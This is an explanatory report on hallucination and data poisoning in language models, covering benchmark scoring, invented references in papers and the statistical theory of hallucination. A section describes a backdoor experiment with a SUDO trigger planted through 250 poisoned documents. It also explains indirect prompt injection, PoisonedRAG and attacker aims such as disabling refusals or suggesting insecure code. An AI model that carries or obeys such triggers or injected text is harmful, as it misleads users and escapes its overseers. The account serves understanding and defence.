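# Hallucination and data poisoning in deployed language models: causes, remedies and regulation

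## What are hallucination and data poisoning?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and writes text in reply. People use products built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, for search, writing, tutoring and advice. Hallucination and data poisoning are two ways these models go wrong. A model hallucinates when it confidently states something false or unsupported. An outsider poisons a model by tampering with the data it learns from in order to change what it does. Both failures start in training, so explaining either one requires first explaining how developers make a model.

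### How a language model is made and used

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

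p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The formula assigns a high probability to sentences that resemble the model's training text, but it has no term for whether they are true.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which number in the billions in a large model. Developers set these parameters in stages. In pretraining, they run the model over a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust the parameters step by step to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training data. Nobody reads that much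 text before a model learns from it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining text also has no "true" or "false" labels, so the model gets only examples of fluent language.

A pretrained model continues text, which often doesn't produce a useful answer, so developers use post-training to turn the model into an assistant. In the pipeline that Vassilev and colleagues describe, developers first train the model on a small, high-quality set of ideal answers. People then compare alternative answers, and a separate reward model is trained to predict which ones they prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers also use post-training to reduce errors and encourage abstention, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know".

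The organisation that does all this, the provider, is often separate from the deployer, which uses the model in its own work or service. Some providers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In everyday use the parameters normally stay fixed, while the input text changes from one request to the next. This text includes the deployer's standing instructions, the user's question and, in many products, material from outside sources. Retrieval software fetches documents or web pages when the user asks a question and adds them to the input, so the deployer can update the information without training the model again. Other tools run calculations or send emails. An agent is a system that repeatedly uses the model's output to choose an action and feeds the result back to the model.

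A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, as a single sequence of tokens. This design has large consequences for security because nothing in the format distinguishes a deployer's command from a sentence on a web page.

### Hallucination

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example of hallucination in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In November 2025 they asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which does not fit the letters, and added that it traded on the New York Stock Exchange. All three were wrong, although the question contained no trick and nobody had tampered with anything. None of them abstained or asked for context. A diagram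 in the paper shows the Production Guild of Great Britain as a possible answer, along with "I don't know".

A hallucination, on the definition that fits this case, is a plausible, confidently stated output that is false or that its claimed source does not support. If a user supplies a lease with a 30-day notice period and the model's summary says 60 days, the summary misreports its source, which researchers call a failure of faithfulness. The PGGB answers are failures of factuality, because they are false about the world. If the lease itself misstates the law, a summary that repeats the error as law is faithful but false, and silently correcting the mistake would make the summary unfaithful.

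A reader can check an answer's faithfulness against the source alone, but needs an independent record of the truth to check its factuality. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of detection methods that such a record may not exist for open-ended advice or forecasts.

Researchers have never settled on one definition of hallucination. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026), early work on language processing used the word for text that was unfaithful to a given source, and the meaning spread to factual errors, faulty reasoning and ignored instructions once general-purpose models arrived. A common scheme divides hallucinations into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but the meanings of these labels have shifted too. Kim and colleagues define an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the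 source, whereas Müller and colleagues describe it as one that arises from internal inconsistency.

Researchers also disagree about whether an error must be confident to count as a hallucination. Kim and colleagues call a response confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. They exclude responses such as "I'm not sure, but maybe…" because a hedge warns the reader to check. They audited papers from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 with "hallucination" in the title, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Of these, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so. The survey is small, but the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on any hallucination rate reported without a definition. Two researchers could score the same answers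 and report different rates because only one of them counts hedged errors.

Confidence can also mean a number, the probability a model assigns to its answer. A language model is well calibrated if the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other figure. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain. They use two extreme cases to show that calibration is different from reliability. A model that attaches 0% confidence to every answer has perfect calibration if it is always wrong, and the worst possible calibration if it is always right. A model's internal probabilities can also be well calibrated without the user ever seeing them.

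Some researchers object to the word "hallucination". It comes from psychiatry, where it means a vivid perception without an external stimulus, and a language model perceives nothing. Müller and colleagues report a philosophical version of this objection, made by Hicks and others in 2024, that the term wrongly implies misperception when the model is indifferent to truth. The main alternative is "confabulation", which clinicians use for false accounts that patients produce to fill gaps in memory, with no intent to deceive. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication".

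The rival term, "confabulation", already has conflicting technical meanings. Kim and colleagues reserve it for an error that persists under every rewording they try. If some rewording brings out the correct answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion", after the way people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* instead uses "confabulation" for arbitrary answers that contradict one another when someone repeats the question. A model that gives the same wrong date however the question is worded would be confabulating only by Kim and colleagues' definition. Replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation" would therefore not remove the confusion, and the older word works well enough when writers define it.

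### Data poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, notes that pretraining data includes personal websites and blog posts, so anyone can publish text that may end up in a training set. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can also buy a listed domain and change what developers download from it. Attackers can target post-training as well, since developers may collect example answers and preference judgements from many people.

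The best-known use of poisoning is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, called the trigger, appears. In an experiment with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Anthropic added documents to pretraining data in which ordinary text was followed by the word SUDO in angle brackets and then by random gibberish. Successfully poisoned models wrote normally until the trigger appeared in a prompt, then produced gibberish. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, 250 such documents were enough. The researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure. An attacker would more likely want a phrase that switches off a model's refusals, or a coding assistant that suggests insecure code.

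A good trigger rarely comes up in normal use, because users who saw the planted behaviour would grow suspicious. But some poisoning needs no secret phrase. If an attacker wants to change what a model says about one company or one medicine, an ordinary question on that subject is enough to produce the altered answer.

People often confuse data poisoning with prompt injection, an attack that works at the time of use. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that retrieval software then fetches. The model follows the hidden instructions because it receives commands and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to SQL injection, in which input to a database is executed as a command. Injected text affects the model only while it is in the model's context, so a deployer can stop the attack by removing the page, whereas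 poisoned data changes the model's parameters and continues to affect it after the source page is gone.

The same page can serve either purpose, depending on whether a developer collects it for training or a search tool opens it during a conversation. It can even serve both, because an attacker who has poisoned a model could place the trigger on a website and wait for the model to read it there. Vassilev and colleagues also list PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants text in the store of documents that a retrieval system searches. Despite its name, this attack is not data poisoning as defined here, because it does not change the training data.

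### How the two failures compare

Hallucination occurs in ordinary use without an attacker, and anyone with a set of questions and their correct answers can measure some of it. Poisoning is deliberate, and a backdoor may never show up in ordinary tests because a tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to type it. In Anthropic's experiment, the poisoned models gave normal continuations whenever the trigger was absent. A good score on a standard test is therefore almost no evidence that a model is free of backdoors, though it is some evidence about hallucination.

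Researchers have also studied the two subjects separately. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude from their taxonomy inaccuracies that no adversary caused, while most researchers who study hallucination assume that nobody has interfered with the model. To a user, however, a false claim about a medicine looks the same whether the model made it up or somebody planted it.

Hallucination and data poisoning can both occur without a faulty line of code. Even when the training code works exactly as intended, it makes a model more likely to produce text like its training text. This is how a model comes to complete "PGGB stands for" with something that merely sounds right, or to follow a planted trigger with gibberish. In conventional software, a wrong result usually traces back to an instruction that a programmer wrote, and correcting that instruction fixes the fault for everyone. In a language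 model, the fault lies in the parameters, and no one can simply look up the few numbers responsible and correct them.

Developers can change a model's behaviour by training it further, but this does not guarantee that the old behaviour is gone. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning by later users and additional safety training. To remove the influence of particular records exactly, developers have to retrain the model from scratch or from a version saved before it saw them.

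### What would count as a settled fix

There are plenty of remedies for both failures, and many of them help. Müller and colleagues point to more than thirty techniques for hallucination alone, and the evidence consistently shows that they reduce it without eliminating it. A settled fix would need a known residual failure rate that holds across uses and new models.

The standard does not require a hallucination rate of zero. Müller and colleagues describe a proof by Xu and others (2024) that no language model can match a computable standard of truth on every possible input. OpenAI denies that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can abstain when it is uncertain. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a model that answers "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates but is useless. A residual hallucination rate therefore means little without the share of questions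 the model answers correctly.

The rate also has to hold across uses, because people ask questions that are not in the test set and some mistakes do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented acronym with an invented capacity limit for an elevator. A method that works on trivia might fail on building regulations, and anyone deploying it for that purpose needs to know. The rate also has to hold across new models. Each comes from a new training run, so even a careful measurement of last year's model may not apply to its successor.

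For poisoning, the standard should measure how often an attacker with given resources, who knows about the defence and tries to work around it, would still succeed. An average failure rate over ordinary questions is useless here because the attacker chooses both the planted data and when to use the trigger.

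## How often do current models hallucinate?

Published hallucination rates for current models range from a few per cent to nearly 90%, and one model can be at both ends of that range. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a rate of 7% on a leaderboard of document summaries in July 2026. On AA-Omniscience, a set of hard factual questions, its rate was above 86%, since *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports 86% for its successor, GPT-5.5, and calls that a modest improvement. Both of GPT-5.4's rates can be right because the two tests set different tasks and divide the errors by different totals.

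### What the tests ask and how they score

SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, consists of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single undisputed answer. People wrote the questions, and a grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The simplest score is the share of correct answers, but it counts a false statement the same as an "I don't know". OpenAI therefore also suggested an average score in which a correct answer earns one point, an unattempted question earns zero and an incorrect answer loses points.

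Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built AA-Omniscience around that suggestion and set the cost of an error at one full point. The original version, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model gets no documents and no web search, and its instructions say to answer only if it is confident. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The grading model accepts "24.8" as correct, marks "25" as partly correct and "28.0" as incorrect, and records an admission of uncertainty as not attempted. From these four counts the company computes three scores:

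accuracy = correct ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, so it excludes correct answers.

The questions are also deliberately hard. Jackson and colleagues used software to write them from authoritative sources, tested them on models from many developers and kept a set difficult enough to distinguish between the best models. A high error rate on such a set is weak evidence of how often chatbots mislead people who ask easy questions, such as what the capital of Peru is, or people whose chatbots can search the web.

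Summarisation tests instead measure whether a model stays faithful to a source it is given. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, gives each model the same documents to summarise, and a separate model trained for the job checks whether the source supports each summary. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that fail the check, and Vectara reports refusals separately. The rates are low because the model is given the facts. Voss reports 3.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Jackson and colleagues single out for its high hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience.

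Even when models are given the documents, their scores depend heavily on the scoring rule. In a test of 120 legal tasks that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal software company Harvey, three judging models check each finished task against the case documents. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a single material hallucination reduces the score for that task to zero, however good the rest of the work is. This is closer to how a court would treat a brief with one invented precedent, but the resulting score can't be compared with Vectara's or SimpleQA's percentages.

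### 86% of what?

GPT-5.5 shows how much the denominator matters. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis reported that it had answered 57% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, the highest accuracy of any model at the time, and that its hallucination rate was 86%. Many readers would take this to mean that 86% of its answers were false, which is impossible if 57% were right. The 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 did not get right:

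0.43 × 0.86 ≈ 0.37

GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of the questions incorrectly. This matches its net score of 20 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard from the same month, which is the 57% it answered correctly minus the 37% it got wrong. It gave a partial answer or none to the remaining 6%.

A third figure is the share of the model's answers that were wrong. If we leave partial answers aside, GPT-5.5 answered 94% of the questions and gave a wrong answer to 37% of all questions, so 39% of its answers were wrong. This figure is useful to someone deciding whether to believe the model's answer to a question of this difficulty. The 86% is more useful to a developer who wants to know what the model does when it lacks the answer.

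Writers regularly mix these up. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark* claims that the model produced 1.51 confident falsehoods for every correct answer, which is 86 divided by 57. The correct calculation is 37 divided by 57, or about 0.65. Voss makes a similar mistake in writing that Grok 4.2, a model from xAI, hallucinated on roughly 22% of questions. A version of that model did have a 22% rate on the April leaderboard, but that rate counts only the questions it failed to answer correctly.

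A model can also achieve a low hallucination rate by answering very few questions. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%, but it is a very small model that almost certainly declined most of the questions. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, a model that declined every question would have placed fourth out of 36, with a net score of zero.

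### The standings in late 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The table below gives results from both versions. The share of wrong answers and every figure marked ≈ are calculated from the company's published scores.

| Model and setting | Version | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate |
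|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | ≈49% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 1 | 57% | ≈37% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 1 | ≈46% | ≈20% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 | ≈55% | ≈22% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1.1 | 68% | ≈22% | ≈69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1 | ≈59% | ≈5% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on version 1.1, but it answers more than a fifth of the questions incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon gets fewer right but leads on net score, with 54 to Fable 5.1's 46, because it gets far fewer wrong. It avoids wrong answers by giving a partial answer or none to roughly 36% of the questions. Which model is better depends on how serious a wrong answer would be for the person asking.

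The figure for Gemini 4 Carbon needs some untangling. On 13 November 2026 Voss reported that Artificial Analysis had measured a hallucination rate of 4.2% for this model, which Google had not yet released, and that this was the lowest among models with at least 45% of answers correct. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Carbon 11%. The model with 4% is Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, so the likeliest explanation is that Voss confused the two. (The Vectara figures above come from the same article and deserve some caution for that reason.)

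Neither rate is the share of all answers that are wrong. If Carbon's rate really were 4.2%, and it got at least 45% of the questions right, then at most 2.3% of all its answers would be wrong. With the 11% that Artificial Analysis publishes, the share is about 5%. Argon's net score is outside the top three, so it can't be above 46. With a 4% rate, this means that Argon answered fewer than half of the questions correctly and left a great many without a full answer.

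### Invented citations in published papers

Benchmarks don't measure how many false statements end up in documents that people rely on. Researchers can count some of them by checking whether the papers cited in scientific articles exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed journal articles.

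The researchers extracted the title of each cited work and searched for it in an index built from two large research catalogues, which matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the rest were not academic works, or the software had misread their titles. A language model was used to remove the former and re-read the latter, which left 1.54% unmatched, and the researchers then looked these up on Google Scholar. The references that still had no match included typing errors and obscure publications, so they never labelled an individual reference as a hallucination. The unmatched share had been fairly stable through late 2022, before language models were in wide use. The researchers took that share as a baseline and counted only the excess above it.

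By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts papers in social science and law. The steepest growth began in mid-2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references in the four collections for all of 2025, assuming the trend up to August held until December.

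The rise is spread across many authors rather than confined to a handful of careless ones. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match grew by only 0.1. This pattern suggests that many authors accept a model's suggestions without checking each one, as some lawyers have done in court filings. Review catches few of the errors. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references that were later published in journals, and 85.3% of those references remained in the published versions.

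The method relies on the inference that language models caused the whole excess. The arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of machine writing also have more invented references, which supports this inference, though the correlation is only moderate (0.44). It is also hard to think of another cause that would raise the rate in four separate collections over the same few years. If anything, the count is probably too low, because it covers only titles that don't exist. It leaves out real papers cited for claims they don't contain, an error that Zhao and colleagues believe is more common.

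The 0.39% figure is a share of all references in every paper, including those that authors found for themselves, so it does not measure how often models invent citations. Zhao and colleagues review experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models asked directly for references invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of them. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of 69,557 citations from ten commercial models, found no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that did not ask for them. The audit concludes that citation hallucination is "induced, not intrinsic". That goes too far as a statement about hallucination in general, since the chatbots that made up a meaning for PGGB had only been asked a simple question.

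### What has fallen, and which comparisons fail

The clearest improvement is on a fixed set of questions, version 1 of AA-Omniscience. The best net score rose from 4.8 at launch to 44 in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra held the lead, and the highest accuracy rose from 39% to 67% over the same period. Some leading models also give fewer wrong answers when they can't answer correctly.

A model can make one of these kinds of progress without the other. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the hallucination rate rose from 81% to 86%, while wrong answers fell from about 49% of all questions to 37%. The newer model got far more questions right, but on the rest it was slightly more likely to give a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. Google's models improved in the other way. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives Gemini 3 Pro a hallucination rate of 88%, and Artificial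 Analysis later listed its accuracy at 56%, which means it answered about 39% of all questions wrongly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, its successor, was correct about as often but wrong on only about 22% of questions. Almost all of that drop came from withholding answers or giving partial ones.

Developers' own figures need the same care. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on its test of factual recall and 55% fewer on its test with web search. Yet The Decoder reports the same 88% hallucination rate for both models on AA-Omniscience. Both reports can be right, because a model that answers more questions correctly makes fewer errors even if it gives a wrong answer, instead of declining to answer, on the same share of the rest. DeepMind created both the model and the tests, but it didn't claim to have solved the problem. Gemini 3 Pro had the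 best overall score on the company's suite of factuality tests, at 68.8%.

The record on citations is mixed. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an early study by Walters and Wilder, who found that GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of the references they asked for and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. The 2026 audit of ten models found that improvement since then depended on the provider. Meanwhile, the number of invented references in published papers was still rising when Zhao and colleagues' data ended. Wider use can increase the total number of errors even as models improve, so this rise does not show that the models got worse, only that better models had not been enough to keep invented references out of print.

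GPT-3.5's 55%, GPT-5.5's 86% and the 0.39% on arXiv are three different quantities, so they do not show how hallucination has changed over time. Scores from two versions of the same benchmark can also be hard to compare. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy, removed 600 that it had published, added new ones and corrected others. It warns that most models score lower as a result and that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Claude Fable 5.1, however, scored 43 on the old set and 46 on the new one, running at maximum effort both times.

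## Why does learning from text produce false statements?

After pretraining alone, a model will complete "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" with a date, because a date almost always follows such words. It will spell the month correctly, since "September" is spelled the same way in millions of documents. But if none of those documents gives Kalai's birthday, the model can't work it out from the rest of the text, and it still produces a date. Post-training doesn't reliably fix this. In May 2025, researchers at OpenAI asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for their colleague Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

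False or outdated training text explains some of these errors, but the statistical theory of hallucination shows that they would occur even if every sentence in the training data were true.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) considers arbitrary facts, which no rule links to other facts. One example is that a woman named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but a program that uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences of this kind will mostly write false ones. Arithmetic is different because a model can learn the rule that makes 572 smaller than 120,523, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get such things wrong.

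Training data leaves some facts out even in the easiest setting for a model, where every training document is true and contains at most one arbitrary fact, the world doesn't change, and there are no prompts to mislead the model. In 1953, I. J. Good published a method, found by Alan Turing, for estimating how much a sample leaves out. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 facts, counting repeats, and 200 of them appear exactly once. If we remove one of the 1,000 at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining 999 don't include it. The next fact drawn from the same source therefore has roughly a 20% chance of being new.

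A model that matches its source must allow for this. If a fifth of the facts in fresh text are new, the model should give about a fifth of its probability to statements it has not seen. It has no way to tell which of those are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that fifth goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala turn this into a bound that holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

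hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The hallucination rate here is the share of the model's output that is false, and n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when there are many ways to be wrong and a lot of data. If half of all posts about lunch describe a meal that no other post mentions, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it reports.

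For this bound, Kalai and Vempala define calibration by comparing a model's probabilities with how often pieces of information appear in the source text, rather than comparing its confidence with how often it is right. If a calibrated model generates each of a group of statements with probability z, those statements have an average probability of z in the source.

The result also explains why the older "trigram" models, which predicted each word from the two before it, were not known for hallucination. They mostly produced gibberish, and a model's errors become plausible only once it predicts text well.

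### Generating a statement and judging one

A good model misspells words far less often than it gets birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues treat all errors in one framework by comparing the task of writing a statement with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

They divide a finite set of plausible statements into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Then they imagine a test in which half the items come from error-free training text and half are random picks from E. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test. If the model gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the classifier labels it valid. Otherwise it labels it an error. Theorem 1 connects the two tasks:

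err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

On the left, err is the probability that a statement the model generates is an error. The term err_iiv is the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, so it is small when errors far outnumber valid statements. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the absolute difference between the share of training text that scores above the threshold and the share of the model's own output that does.

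The factor of two comes from the make-up of the test. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the classifier wrongly accepts one, the model must generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share of the test. The classifier can also wrongly reject true statements. Suppose the ones it rejects make up 10% of the training text, and so 5% of the test. About 10% of a calibrated model's output must then also fall below the threshold of 1/|E|. True statements can make up very little of that 10%, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be false.

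A single birthday is enough to check the arithmetic. One date is right and 364 are wrong, and a model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. Its only mistake is the right date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. Nothing in the training text or the output scores above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

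This ignorant model has a perfect δ, so a small δ is not evidence of knowledge. Pretraining tends to produce a small δ anyway. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying all the model's probabilities above the threshold by a common factor, then rescaling so that the total is still one. They show that δ equals how steeply the training loss changes as that factor moves away from one. If δ were large, a simple rescaling would improve the model's predictions, and training would normally have found it. The argument holds only if the model is flexible enough to make that adjustment, and only while developers are training it to predict text.

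Theorem 2 extends the result to models that answer prompts. It replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. "I don't know" counts as valid, so a birthday question has two valid answers and 364 wrong ones.

### The singleton bound in numbers

Theorem 3 brings back the facts that appear once. Kalai and colleagues assume that each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random and unrelated to the answers to other prompts. The training text either gives that answer or abstains. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With at least 99% probability, whatever the training method,

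err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt and ln is the natural logarithm. The proof by Kalai and colleagues depends on a neat observation. The answers to unseen prompts have no influence on training, so one can imagine drawing them at random after training has finished. No method can then do better than a coin flip at classifying them.

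Take birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates for each person, perfect calibration and 100 million training examples. The square root of N is 10,000 and its logarithm is about 18.4, so

err ≥ 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − 0 = 0.18

At least 18% of the model's responses will be wrong dates. With 1,000 examples, the term containing N grows to about 2.4 and the bound falls to roughly −2.2, which rules out no error rate. At this singleton rate, the bound is positive only above about 330,000 examples. The bound is lower at small N because of the margin needed for 99% certainty, so a lower bound doesn't mean that models trained on less data make fewer errors.

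Theorem 3 also gives an upper bound on the error rate of a simple calibrated method, which memorises every answer it has seen and guesses at random on the rest, abstaining at the same rate as in the training text. With 100 million examples, its error rate would be at most about 20.1%. In this idealised world, the singleton rate therefore nearly determines the lowest error rate that a calibrated model can achieve.

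The 18% is a share of all responses, including abstentions, to prompts that appear with the same frequency as in the training text. It doesn't predict how often a chatbot will answer users' questions about birthdays incorrectly, since people tend to ask about celebrities, whose birthdays appear many times in that text. Obituaries and the minutes of town meetings are more likely sources of singletons. Country capitals have a singleton rate of zero, so the bound sets no minimum error rate for them, and models rarely get them wrong.

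Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not avoid the theorem's result, which holds for any number of them. A calibrated model learns to abstain as often as the writers of its training text did, and they abstained when they themselves didn't know something. Someone writing an obituary knows the dead person's birthday and has no reason to abstain, so the model learns to give a birthday even when it has not learned the correct one.

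Das and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Innovation* that the bound is difficult to test on a commercial model because outsiders rarely have the training data. Researchers have used toy models instead. Miao and Kearns created 10,000 invented biographies, each with a name, a date of birth, an employer and four other details, and sampled from them to train simple models that predict each word from the few before it. Kalai and colleagues say the results largely support the predicted link between singletons, calibration and hallucination. The results are useful evidence for the mathematics, but randomly assembled biographies fit the theorem's assumptions almost automatically.

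### Causes the singleton bound leaves out

Language models sometimes make false statements about things they had ample opportunity to learn. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, and other leading chatbots gave answers as high as 7. The correct answer is one, which can be seen from the question itself. Models make this mistake because they receive text as tokens rather than letters, which makes letters hard to count.

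Kalai and colleagues treat this as a case of a poor model, which their reduction also covers. If even the best classifier that a type of model can provide makes many mistakes, Theorem 2 implies that every model of that type will generate many errors. Their example is the trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" should end with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so a trigram model can't tell them apart. It must be wrong at least half the time, however often both sentences appeared in its training data.

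Invented references are harder to explain. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so a paper's title usually appears in many places, and the singleton rate for titles should be low. Yet when the same OpenAI researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each made up a different one, and none gave the right year. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a cause, because a model has to fit a huge number of titles into its parameters along with everything else. Kalai and colleagues add that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text. Both conjectures are plausible, but neither paper tests them. Invented references may still be easier to prevent than invented birthdays, because the correct titles are on record and software can look them up.

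Errors in the training data also lead models to make false statements. A model trained on a popular myth may repeat it, and a model trained last year will name last year's office-holders. The theorems assume training data without such errors, which shows that hallucination doesn't depend on them. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates with real data.

Finally, some questions have no answer that anyone could find. A person may never have made their birthday public, or the question may assume something that doesn't exist. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". No true list of names can follow, and writers who begin this way seldom stop to say so. More data and larger models won't help with these questions, so even a model that had learned every recorded fact would sometimes need to abstain.

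The lunch argument also doesn't extend to unfaithful summaries. Because the model has the source text, software could in principle check each claim in the summary against it and remove any that the source doesn't support. Kalai and Vempala therefore find no clear statistical reason why such errors must occur, though models do make them.

### The case for inevitability

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no amount of data or engineering can remove hallucination. Their argument relies on computability theory, which studies what computer programs can and can't do. They treat a language model as a program that always returns an output, and the truth as a function f that assigns one correct output to every input. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it disagrees with f on at least one input.

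The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models under consideration, at every stage of training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and list all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Now define the truth so that it contradicts the first model on the first input, the second model on the second input, and so on down the list:

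f(sᵢ) ≠ hᵢ(sᵢ) for every i

Every model on the list is now wrong on at least one input. Xu and colleagues then make f(sᵢ) differ from the outputs of all the models up to hᵢ, so that each model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. The result holds for any architecture and any amount of training data, so no model can prevent its own hallucinations in every such world by checking its work.

The mathematics is sound, but it falls far short of establishing a claim about chatbots. The proof first fixes a list of models, then constructs a set of correct answers that each model on the list gets wrong somewhere. Those answers are computable, so some program outside the list gets them all right. Nothing suggests that the birthdays of real people, or the load limits of real elevators, are arranged to contradict existing models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which repeats the argument,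 acknowledges that the proof needs a standard of truth defined outside the set of models.

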